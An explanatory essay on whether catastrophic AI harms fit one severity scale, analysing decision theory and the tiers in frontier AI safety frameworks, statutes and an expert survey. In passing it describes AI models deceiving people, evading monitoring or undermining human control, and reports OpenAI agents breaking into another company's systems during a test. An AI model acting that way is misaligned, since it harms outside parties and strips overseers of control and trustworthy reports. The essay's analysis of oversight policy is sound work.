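# Can catastrophic AI outcomes be ranked on one scale of severity?

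## What ranking outcomes by severity requires

Companies, legislators and researchers often sort the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into severity tiers with names such as "severe", "critical" or "catastrophic". These tiers appear in AI companies' safety policies, in statutes, and in risk registers, which are lists of possible harms with a rating for each. Some tiers help decide whether a company may continue training a model or release it. Putting the tiers in order suggests that bad outcomes fall on a single scale from less to more severe, so that any two of them can be compared.

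Some outcomes are hard to rank against each other, such as a permanent dictatorship in which few people die and a pandemic that kills ten million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks on a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", covers both more than a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. The pandemic is worse than the dictatorship if lock-in is about as bad as one million deaths, but not if it is about as bad as 100 million. Counting deaths more carefully would not settle which figure to use.

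### Severity, risk and capability

An outcome is a state of affairs in the world, such as a pandemic or human extinction. Its severity is how bad it would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Risk, by contrast, depends on both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, uses almost the same wording. Often the two are multiplied. Baum (2009), in a review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the general definition of risk as probability times magnitude.

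A one-in-a-hundred chance of ten million deaths and the certainty of 100,000 deaths are equal risks when measured by expected deaths, since both come to 100,000. But the first outcome, if it happened, would involve a hundred times as many deaths as the second. A list of AI risks in order of importance therefore doesn't show which outcome on it would be worst.

A model's capability is what it can do or help someone do, which is different from the severity of an outcome. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes capability thresholds as levels at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly use such thresholds as a proxy for risk instead of stating the likelihood and severity of harm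 directly. The "High" and "Critical" tiers that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes from OpenAI are such capability levels. The same capability can contribute to outcomes of very different severity. Skill at designing pathogens might contribute to a local outbreak or a pandemic, or cause no harm if nobody misuses it.

### Five invented outcomes

The following five outcomes are invented. Nobody forecasts these figures, which serve only to keep the comparisons definite.

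| Outcome | Deaths | Economic loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 10 million | $2 trillion | Ten years |
| Infrastructure collapse | 100,000 | $10 trillion | Two years |
| Permanent dictatorship | 10,000 | $5 trillion | None |
| Extinction | Everyone | Everything | None |
| Mass suffering | No fixed number | No fixed amount | None: a lasting future in which most lives are worse than no life |

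Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book that Baum reviews, count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The pandemic meets the threshold for deaths and the infrastructure collapse meets the one for damage. The dictatorship meets neither, so it isn't a global catastrophe under this definition. Yet Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, place this kind of dictatorship, a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime", in their highest band, existential risk, because humanity could never recover its full potential afterwards. They place the 1918 influenza one band lower, although it killed 50 to 100 million people, several times as many as the invented pandemic.

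Extinction is at least as bad as each of the first three outcomes on every column of the table, and worse on at least one. Decision theorists call this relation dominance, and it holds however much weight anyone gives to deaths, money or time. None of the first three outcomes dominates another, because the pandemic kills the most people, the infrastructure collapse costs the most, and the dictatorship lasts the longest. Mass suffering hardly fits the columns, since the people in that future are alive and its economy might be large.

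### Completeness and transitivity

A single ranking of outcomes by severity has to meet two conditions. Here, A ≽ B means "A is at least as severe as B".

- Completeness: for any two outcomes A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, A and B are equally severe.
- Transitivity: for any three outcomes, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out these conditions for a person's preferences. They also apply to severity because, as the encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) points out, claims that one thing is objectively better or worse than another follow the same logic. A ranking that meets both conditions is a complete ordering. A transitive ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial ordering. Ranking the first four test outcomes by deaths alone gives a complete ordering, since any two death counts can be compared.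 Ranking them by dominance gives a partial ordering, with extinction at the top and the other three unranked relative to each other.

Completeness is a strong demand when the things to compare are very different. The entry on decision theory questions whether a person should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The entry on preferences uses the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, and gives several reasons why a person might be unable to rank them. There may be a fact about which is worse that the person has not yet thought or learned enough to find. There may be more than one acceptable ranking, with no reason to favour any of them. Or the two losses may not be comparable at all. More research would help to rank the dictatorship against the pandemic if the difficulty is of the first kind,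 but not if it is of the last.

Economists who hold the revealed preference theory identify preference with choice. A person facing two options must end up with one of them, so on this theory preferences are automatically complete, meaning that any two options can be compared. Most philosophers and decision theorists reject this reading and treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. Their reading is better for severity, because a government with money for only one programme may choose between pandemic defences and safeguards against a coup without having a view on which outcome is worse.

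A natural way of comparing the test outcomes violates transitivity, although transitivity looks like the safer assumption. Suppose the more severe of two outcomes is the one that is worse on more of the three columns. The pandemic is then worse than the infrastructure collapse, because it kills more people and takes longer to recover from. The infrastructure collapse is worse than the dictatorship, because it causes more deaths and a larger economic loss. But the dictatorship is worse than the pandemic, because it causes a larger economic loss and never ends. The ranking is circular, so no outcome is the worst.

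The usual argument against such circles is the money pump. A government that faces the pandemic and judges by this rule should be willing to pay a little to face the infrastructure collapse instead. It should then pay a little more to swap the collapse for the dictatorship, and more again to swap the dictatorship for the pandemic. It would then face the pandemic again with less money, despite having approved of every swap. Critics dispute the assumption that each swap is always worth some payment. The philosopher John Broome argues more directly that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better" and "worse", so a rule that yields a circle has failed to measure badness. Larry Temkin thinks that different features can matter in different comparisons, in which case nothing guarantees transitivity. If Broome is right, the circle is a reason to reject the rule of counting columns, but some other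 rule might still do better.

In a long series of outcomes, each can be about as severe as the next even though the first and last differ greatly. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee each have one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each pair equally good, though the first and last cups plainly differ. The same applies to a series of outcomes in which each has one more death than the last. A tier of "similarly severe" outcomes has to end somewhere in that series, and its boundary will separate two outcomes that hardly differ.

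### What the numbers on a severity scale can mean

Many severity scales number their levels, which requires further assumptions. Single scores can reproduce a ranking of a finite set of outcomes only if the ranking is complete and transitive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. Anyone who gives each outcome one score and reads a higher score as more severe has therefore assumed both conditions. What else one can infer from the scores depends on the type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information.

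An ordinal scale records only the order of the items on it. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid, so a severity scale numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could also be numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50. The number for the fourth level is twice the number for the second level in the original version, but five times as large in the renumbered one. Both versions carry the same information, so the statement "the fourth level is twice as severe as the second" has no meaning on an ordinal scale.

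On an interval scale, the distances between numbers are meaningful as well, but the zero is a convention. Temperature in Celsius is an example. We can compare differences and take averages, but we can't say that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice" and "half" are meaningful. Counts are on a ratio scale, so ten million deaths are a hundred times as many as 100,000. This doesn't establish that the pandemic is a hundred times as *severe* as the infrastructure collapse, because the number of deaths is only one part of severity.

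Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developed a method that uses gambles to build an interval scale of value. To apply it to severity, we would score the infrastructure collapse 0 and extinction 1, then find the gamble between those two that is exactly as bad as the dictatorship for certain. If that gamble has a 2% chance of extinction and a 98% chance of infrastructure collapse, the dictatorship scores 0.02. The method works only for someone who can name the percentage, and a person who cannot rank the dictatorship against the pandemic may well be unable to name it either.

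Averaging severity ratings assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" share the highest mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, although the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm, the top level, and the second 16.6%. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 5, which keeps the levels in the same order, the means become about 4.6 and 4.3, so the tie depends on the assumption of equal steps. That assumption is hard to defend when the upper limit for physical harm rises from 99 casualties at "substantial" to a million deaths at "severe".

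Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, but warned that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank AI harms by order alone because they consider precise severity scores frequently arbitrary. They point out that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, often rate the same incident differently. However, an order cannot be multiplied by a probability to calculate risk in Baum's sense, which requires a severity scale with a zero that means "no harm".

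### Sorting into bands

Placing outcomes in tiers requires less than ranking them. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, distinguishes ranking, which orders items from best to worst, from sorting, which assigns each item to one of several ordered categories fixed in advance. Sorting compares each item with a standard, such as the lower limit of a category, not with other items. A hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, while sorting them into five tiers takes at most 400 comparisons with the four boundaries.

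One of the sorting models in Ersek Uyanık's thesis can be adapted to the test outcomes. Each column gets a boundary, set here at one million deaths, $4 trillion and five years to recover. An outcome goes into the upper band if it passes at least two of the three. The pandemic passes on deaths and recovery, and the dictatorship on money and recovery, so both go into the upper band. The infrastructure collapse passes only on money, so it goes into the lower band. This method doesn't require comparing the pandemic with the dictatorship or assigning a monetary value to a death.

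The bands still rank outcomes. They make the dictatorship more severe than the infrastructure collapse, whereas counting columns gave the reverse. The model ensures that an outcome worse on every criterion never lands in a milder band. When each of two outcomes is worse in some respect, their order depends on where the boundaries lie and how many of them an outcome must pass. A boundary that falls between two such outcomes ranks them even if they are incomparable.

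The tiers are a complete ordering with many ties if sharing a tier means being equally severe, but a partial ordering if it means only that nobody has compared the outcomes. The footnote by Saeri and colleagues fits the second reading, since they allow that two examples in one tier may be far apart.

### Three separate questions

Whether the tiers now in use assume a complete ordering depends on what their authors rank (outcomes or capabilities) and what they mean by placing two items in the same tier.

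A complete ordering of catastrophic outcomes may not exist. Some philosophers argue that certain outcomes are incomparable. Others argue that some harms outrank any amount of lesser ones, which would give an unusual kind of order. A complete ordering might also exist without anyone knowing it.

A decision-maker may not need a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who must choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers the first to each of the others. She does not need to rank the remaining four.

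## What the tiers in AI safety frameworks rank

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, on how they handle models that could help cause a disaster. The current versions are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026). Laws in California and New York, and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, add their own definitions.

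The companies set tiers in two steps. They first decide which harms are severe enough to plan for. Then they write a threat model, an account of how someone (or the AI model itself) could cause such a harm, and look for the level of ability at which that becomes possible, called the capability threshold. Most of the tiers come from this second step, which is mostly not about severity.

### How bad a harm has to be

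OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first four test outcomes easily meet this threshold, even the dictatorship, with 10,000 deaths. Mass suffering meets it only if a life worse than no life counts as a grave injury.

The pandemic, the dictatorship and extinction therefore all count as severe harm. The definition sets a minimum for severe harm but doesn't rank the outcomes above it.

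Like any boundary between bands, the floor still ranks outcomes on opposite sides of it. Suppose one disaster kills 900 people and costs $90 billion, while another kills 3,000 and costs $1 billion. Only the second is severe harm, although the first costs ninety times as much. Anyone who thinks these two disasters are incomparable has to reject the line as a claim about which is worse. They could still accept it as a decision about where to spend effort, and OpenAI's own explanation comes close to that: it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. (The explanation does assume that risks have magnitudes.)

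The legal thresholds are much lower. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, but later amendments lowered it to match California's, so an incident that kills 70 people now meets the threshold when it originally would not have.

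These statutes might not cover the dictatorship. Its 10,000 deaths would probably occur over years rather than in one incident, and a small group could seize a state with an obedient model's help without the model engaging in any of the listed conduct. The statutes would cover a chemical attack with 60 victims. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is wider and has no casualty figure. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it could cover the dictatorship.

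OpenAI now has two floors for "severe harm". In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, but kept its older document as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework sets the floor at more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. (The Californian statute also counts serious injuries.) If "thousands" of people in the older document means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the older floor is 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money.

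Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" without a numerical threshold, in what it calls the "plain meaning" of the words, and deals with SB 53's thresholds in a separate compliance document. The term covers the worst harms that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Extinction clearly qualifies, and the dictatorship and mass suffering fit this definition better than they fit a body count. But it is unclear where the band begins, and whether a war between two regional powers, for example, would be a fundamental destabilization. Anthropic later gives one reference point when it describes the weapons that concern it most as able to cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. This leaves open how to treat an outcome with more deaths than COVID-19 and less economic damage.

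Google separates "significant" from "severe" harm, with severe the worse of the two, and gives neither word a number or an example.

### What a higher tier means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds in each area it tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It is Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. Both definitions refer to the same severe harm, so the two tiers differ in how new the route is.

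In biology and chemistry, a High model can help a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon. A Critical model can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous class of pathogens, or can itself carry out the full process of engineering a biological threat when connected to the right equipment. In this domain, the expected outcome does get worse from High to Critical, since OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorist attacks and Critical with possibly millions of deaths.

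The other two areas are less clear-cut. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks in attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra was the first to reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The third area is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. A High model has an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI does not attach a death toll or dollar figure to either level. It is concerned that its oversight would fall behind, which could contribute to any of the five test outcomes or none.

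The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For cyber offence and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical capability thresholds almost word for word, even though OpenAI lowered the floor for severe harm from thousands of deaths to about 50. This is the clearest evidence that the tiers do not measure severity. The loss-of-control tiers run from a model that deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests to one that outperforms the best human experts and that monitoring cannot reliably catch. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory.

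The European code of practice encourages this design. Companies that sign it must define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must base these tiers on model capabilities, but may add other measures such as risk estimates. A signatory can comply without considering whether the top tier for cyberattacks is worse than the top tier for manipulation.

Meta described its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* as outcome-led. It first listed catastrophic outcomes in two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and then worked back to the threats that could produce them. Meta did not order the list by severity. Its tiers ranked models by how much they would contribute to a threat scenario. A model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario was critical, and Meta would stop developing it. A model that gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario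 was high, and Meta would not release it. The same rules applied to widespread fraud and new biological weapons, which were both on the list.

Google's framework comes closest to ranking outcomes. It has Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The two levels for CBRN weapons both concern the same kind of help to attackers with low to medium resources, and differ mainly in how bad the resulting attack would be. This is a severity ranking, but it has only two levels and no anchors, and it covers only one domain. The lower level for machine-learning research and misalignment is based on whether a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation to undermine human control. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no lower level.

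### Whether shared labels mean equal severity

Companies use the same labels for very different dangers. If a model reaches Critical in any of OpenAI's three areas, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rule treats the ability to design a new pathogen the same as the ability to automate AI research, which looks like a judgement that they are equally serious. Google likewise uses the phrase "severe scale" for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as if the same threshold applied to all three.

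But a company can have the same reason to stop in two cases without thinking them equally bad. OpenAI's halt lasts until it knows what adequate safeguards would be. That reason applies to any capability above the floor that nobody yet knows how to make safe, whether the likely outcome is ten thousand deaths or extinction. At the High level, where OpenAI does know what it wants, the requirements differ by area:

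- Biological and chemical: security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release.
- Cybersecurity: the same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company.
- AI self-improvement: security controls only.

These differences make sense if each requirement addresses a particular threat, but they would be odd if High marked the same level of severity in all three areas. Strong refusals help against a malicious customer, for example, but help much less when the danger is the pace of OpenAI's own research.

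The frameworks do contain some direct comparisons of severity. OpenAI gives priority to testing biological capabilities because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the biological tests as indicators for the whole category. It also expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, apparently compared with radiological ones. Both judgements are plausible, but they require only a partial ordering. Someone can accept both without any view on how a pandemic compares with a nuclear war, let alone with a dictatorship.

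OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons also shows how little its categories depend on severity. To become a tracked category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could achieve it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
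5. The harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible could remedy it.

Severity is one of the five pass-or-fail conditions, so far exceeding its threshold counts no more than barely meeting it. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a research category, for risks it studies but does not yet track with thresholds. It says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A nuclear explosion in a city would pass the severity test far more easily than most cyberattacks, which OpenAI does track. The permanent dictatorship is covered even less, because OpenAI removed persuasion, the tracked risk most closely connected to it, from the framework in 2025.

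Google's recommended security levels are harder to dismiss as evidence of a single ranking, because they apply one scale across domains. The levels describe how well a developer should protect a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Google takes the scale from RAND, a research institute, and adds a level called 2+. It recommends 2+ for the thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

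But Google's reasons show that its scale combines severity with the skill of the likely thief, the prospects for defence and the effect of security on innovation. Google recommends only level 2+ for weapons partly because the attackers who would gain the most are unlikely to be able to steal the model. It recommends the same level for manipulation, arguing that the harm would come slowly and that society has defences. It accepts level 4 for automated research, even though this would hamper innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond all the others on the list. A lower security level therefore does not mean a milder outcome. Weapons and manipulation share level 2+ for unrelated reasons, so their shared level does not show whether a pandemic is worse than a manipulated electorate.

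The assessments are also separate in practice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, covers CBRN and cybersecurity in different chapters, and within CBRN it assesses the critical and tracked levels separately.

The criticism that the tiers assume a single ordering is therefore true only in a weak sense. OpenAI and Google both assume that very different harms can be judged against the same minimum level of severity. A definition that joins deaths and dollar losses with "or" does this explicitly, and also implies an exchange rate between them. Above that minimum, the companies rank capabilities within a domain and make a few comparisons between related threats. The thresholds don't require anyone to decide whether a pandemic is worse than a dictatorship.

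### Why Anthropic moved away from AI Safety Levels

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, came closest to using a single scale. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered levels that applied both to models and to the protections they needed. A single level is hard to assign to a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at AI research, because someone has to decide which ability determines the level.

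Anthropic moved away from ranked levels in stages, which the changelog of its current policy records. In October 2024 it restricted the term "AI Safety Level" to groups of safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds, so that it could match protections to particular abilities instead of broad classes of model. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each next level in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3.0, in February 2026, rewrote the policy around arguments for safety. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should now make a strong case that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe, but can largely choose how to make that case.

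Anthropic explains this last change in the policy's Appendix B. It still uses ASLs to describe its current protections, such as its ASL-3 measures to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. For future capabilities, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument has to cover. In the main text, it concedes that under this approach one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

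Anthropic's reasons for the change concern capabilities and controls, not whether catastrophes fit on one scale. Even if every outcome had an exact severity score, thresholds might not fall into neat groups, because skill at biology and skill at AI research grow at different speeds. The change removes one apparent commitment to a single ordering but leaves open whether such an ordering exists.

The recommendations that replaced the levels still have a rough order. Anthropic lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. The argument has to cover individuals and relatively small teams for known weapons, and groups with millions of dollars and well-trained scientists for new ones. For automated research, it has to cover teams backed by leading states and the developer's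 own staff, up to the chief executive. The standard rises with the strength of the attacker. The threshold for misaligned systems is outside this order because the possible attacker is the AI system itself.

### How companies decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company still has to decide whether to release it. In this second decision, it assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place and considers likelihood, benefits and the behaviour of rivals.

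OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, this judgement depends on the model's capability level, the threat model, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create, but not on the model's benefits. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The newer framework adds that OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm, and that it leaves safety margins. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, so a tier sometimes reflects uncertainty about a model rather than a demonstrated ability.

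Google considers a model acceptable under its framework if it reaches none of the tracked or critical levels. If the model reaches one, Google weighs the effectiveness of the safeguards, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often similar incidents have happened and how bad they were. For critical levels, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has come down far enough. Google says that these assessments involve some subjective analysis, and that it wants safeguards in proportion to the risk to balance safety with innovation. Google weighs benefits more directly in security decisions, where it may accept weaker protection if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

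Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers the remaining risk from each threat, the overall risk, and whether the company believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision.

An example involving a competitor shows how much the three approaches differ. Suppose a company has a model that could help novices make known biological weapons, and a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. A pandemic would be just as severe after the competitor's release, but another such model would add less to its likelihood. Companies call this added likelihood the marginal risk.

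- OpenAI could lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the facts. It would have to judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) summed up the rule as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one, which is accurate but leaves out these conditions.
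- Google could count the competitor's model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. It doesn't list this factor for the deployment of models that accelerate AI research, though it does allow a comparison with other companies' security there.
- Anthropic could go ahead on the strength of the marginal risk, but would have to acknowledge the absolute risk if it considered it significant. If the risk across the industry was high, it would also have to publish a comparison with competitors, the benefits of proceeding, and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the argument played a major part in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would have to approve.

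Anthropic's rules can also become stricter depending on how it compares with its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all of its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it promises to match or exceed their protections, delaying development if necessary. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to one, because it thinks that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers may set the pace.

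These decisions require more comparison than the thresholds do. To judge the overall level of risk, a company has to combine threats of different kinds, and to find that benefits justify the risk, it has to weigh medical or scientific progress against a small chance of catastrophe. A new safeguard might make the pandemic less likely but, by concentrating control over the model, make the dictatorship more likely. No capability threshold would reflect that trade-off, yet anyone who signs off the overall assessment has to judge whether it is worth making. Neither Google nor Anthropic says how to combine harms of different kinds or sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and OpenAI, by using the word "sufficiently", leaves the same question to judgement.

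OpenAI's rules are also about to change. In August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework, with safeguards that cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun the rewrite.

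### The documents compared

| Document | What is ranked | Do ranks compare across domains? | What a rank triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capabilities (High, Critical) in three areas | Labels are shared, and biological threats count as potentially worse than chemical ones | High: safeguards, which differ by area. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
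| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Capabilities (Tiers 1 to 3) for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control | Only the tier numbers are shared | A decision on the remaining risk; no deployment if it is too high |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Capabilities, with harm split into significant and severe | "Severe" is a common floor, and security levels run across domains | A risk assessment and recommended security; a safety case at critical levels |
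| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Four capability or usage thresholds, with no overall levels | Not by threshold, but Risk Reports include an overall risk level | A strong argument for safety, recommended to the whole industry; Anthropic's own planned safeguards |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework of 2025 | How much a model contributes to listed outcomes | Same labels and rules in both domains; outcomes unranked | High: no release. Critical: a stop to development |
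| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Nothing above a single floor | One floor for all listed conduct | Duties to publish and report |
| EU code of practice | Capabilities, in tiers for each systemic risk | No | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

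## How risk registers place different harms on one scale

A risk register puts many kinds of harm in one list with one set of severity levels, so deaths, financial losses, violations of rights and damage to ecosystems all have to share a scale. AI companies can mostly avoid such comparisons, for example between a pandemic and a dictatorship, because their tiers rank capabilities within one domain at a time.

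### Anchor tables

Risk registers usually place different harms on one scale with an anchor table. Each column is a kind of harm, each row is a level of severity, and each cell contains an anchor, an example or number that defines that level for that kind of harm. To rate an outcome, you find the cell that matches it and read off the level. Outcomes in the same row count as equally severe, even if one involves deaths and the other lost privacy.

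The table that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts has five rows and ten columns. Four of the columns are, in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
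| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

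The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination and human rights. The table adapts two earlier sources, a set of severity scales by Simon Mylius and *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper classified harms but left their severity to a future version.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are difficult, and give the example of judging how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. In the table, it is nevertheless equivalent to between 1 and 99 deaths, if "casualties" means deaths.

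Most disasters do several kinds of harm at once. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied. Under this rule, the first four test outcomes are catastrophic: the pandemic because of its deaths, the infrastructure collapse because of its $10 trillion cost, the dictatorship because it is a lock-in, and extinction under almost any column. Mass suffering is also catastrophic if it counts as a global human rights catastrophe. The table distinguishes these outcomes from a data breach but not from each other.

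### What the Delphi study found

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they see the other experts' anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts considered 24 areas of AI risk but rated severity only in areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations.

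Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

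These percentages depend heavily on the anchors. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the table could move some risks across the 10% line. They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, where participants estimated chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, in one case for a catastrophe defined as 800 million deaths. The higher threshold for catastrophe explains part of the difference. Differences in who was asked may explain some of the rest, because specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

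Weapons and cyberattacks, with a 21.0% chance of catastrophe, share the top mean severity of 3.49 with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and competitive dynamics (16.6%). False information is only 0.05 points behind, although its chance is 12.8%. As MIT's *Delphi findings* explain, the score is a weighted mean of the levels 1 to 5, so it treats all steps between levels as equal. Competitive dynamics has 4.9 fewer points than dangerous capabilities at the top level, and can make up for them with 4.9 points that sit one level higher somewhere further down. (The 95% intervals for the two risks overlap, so some of the difference may be chance.)

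This mean combines severity with likelihood, so it isn't strictly a measure of severity either. A risk with a 1% chance of extinction and a 99% chance of negligible harm has a mean of 1.04, while a risk that is certain to cause a $2 million loss and nothing worse has a mean of 3. The second risk scores higher even though extinction is worse than losing $2 million, and it isn't clear that the second risk deserves more attention.

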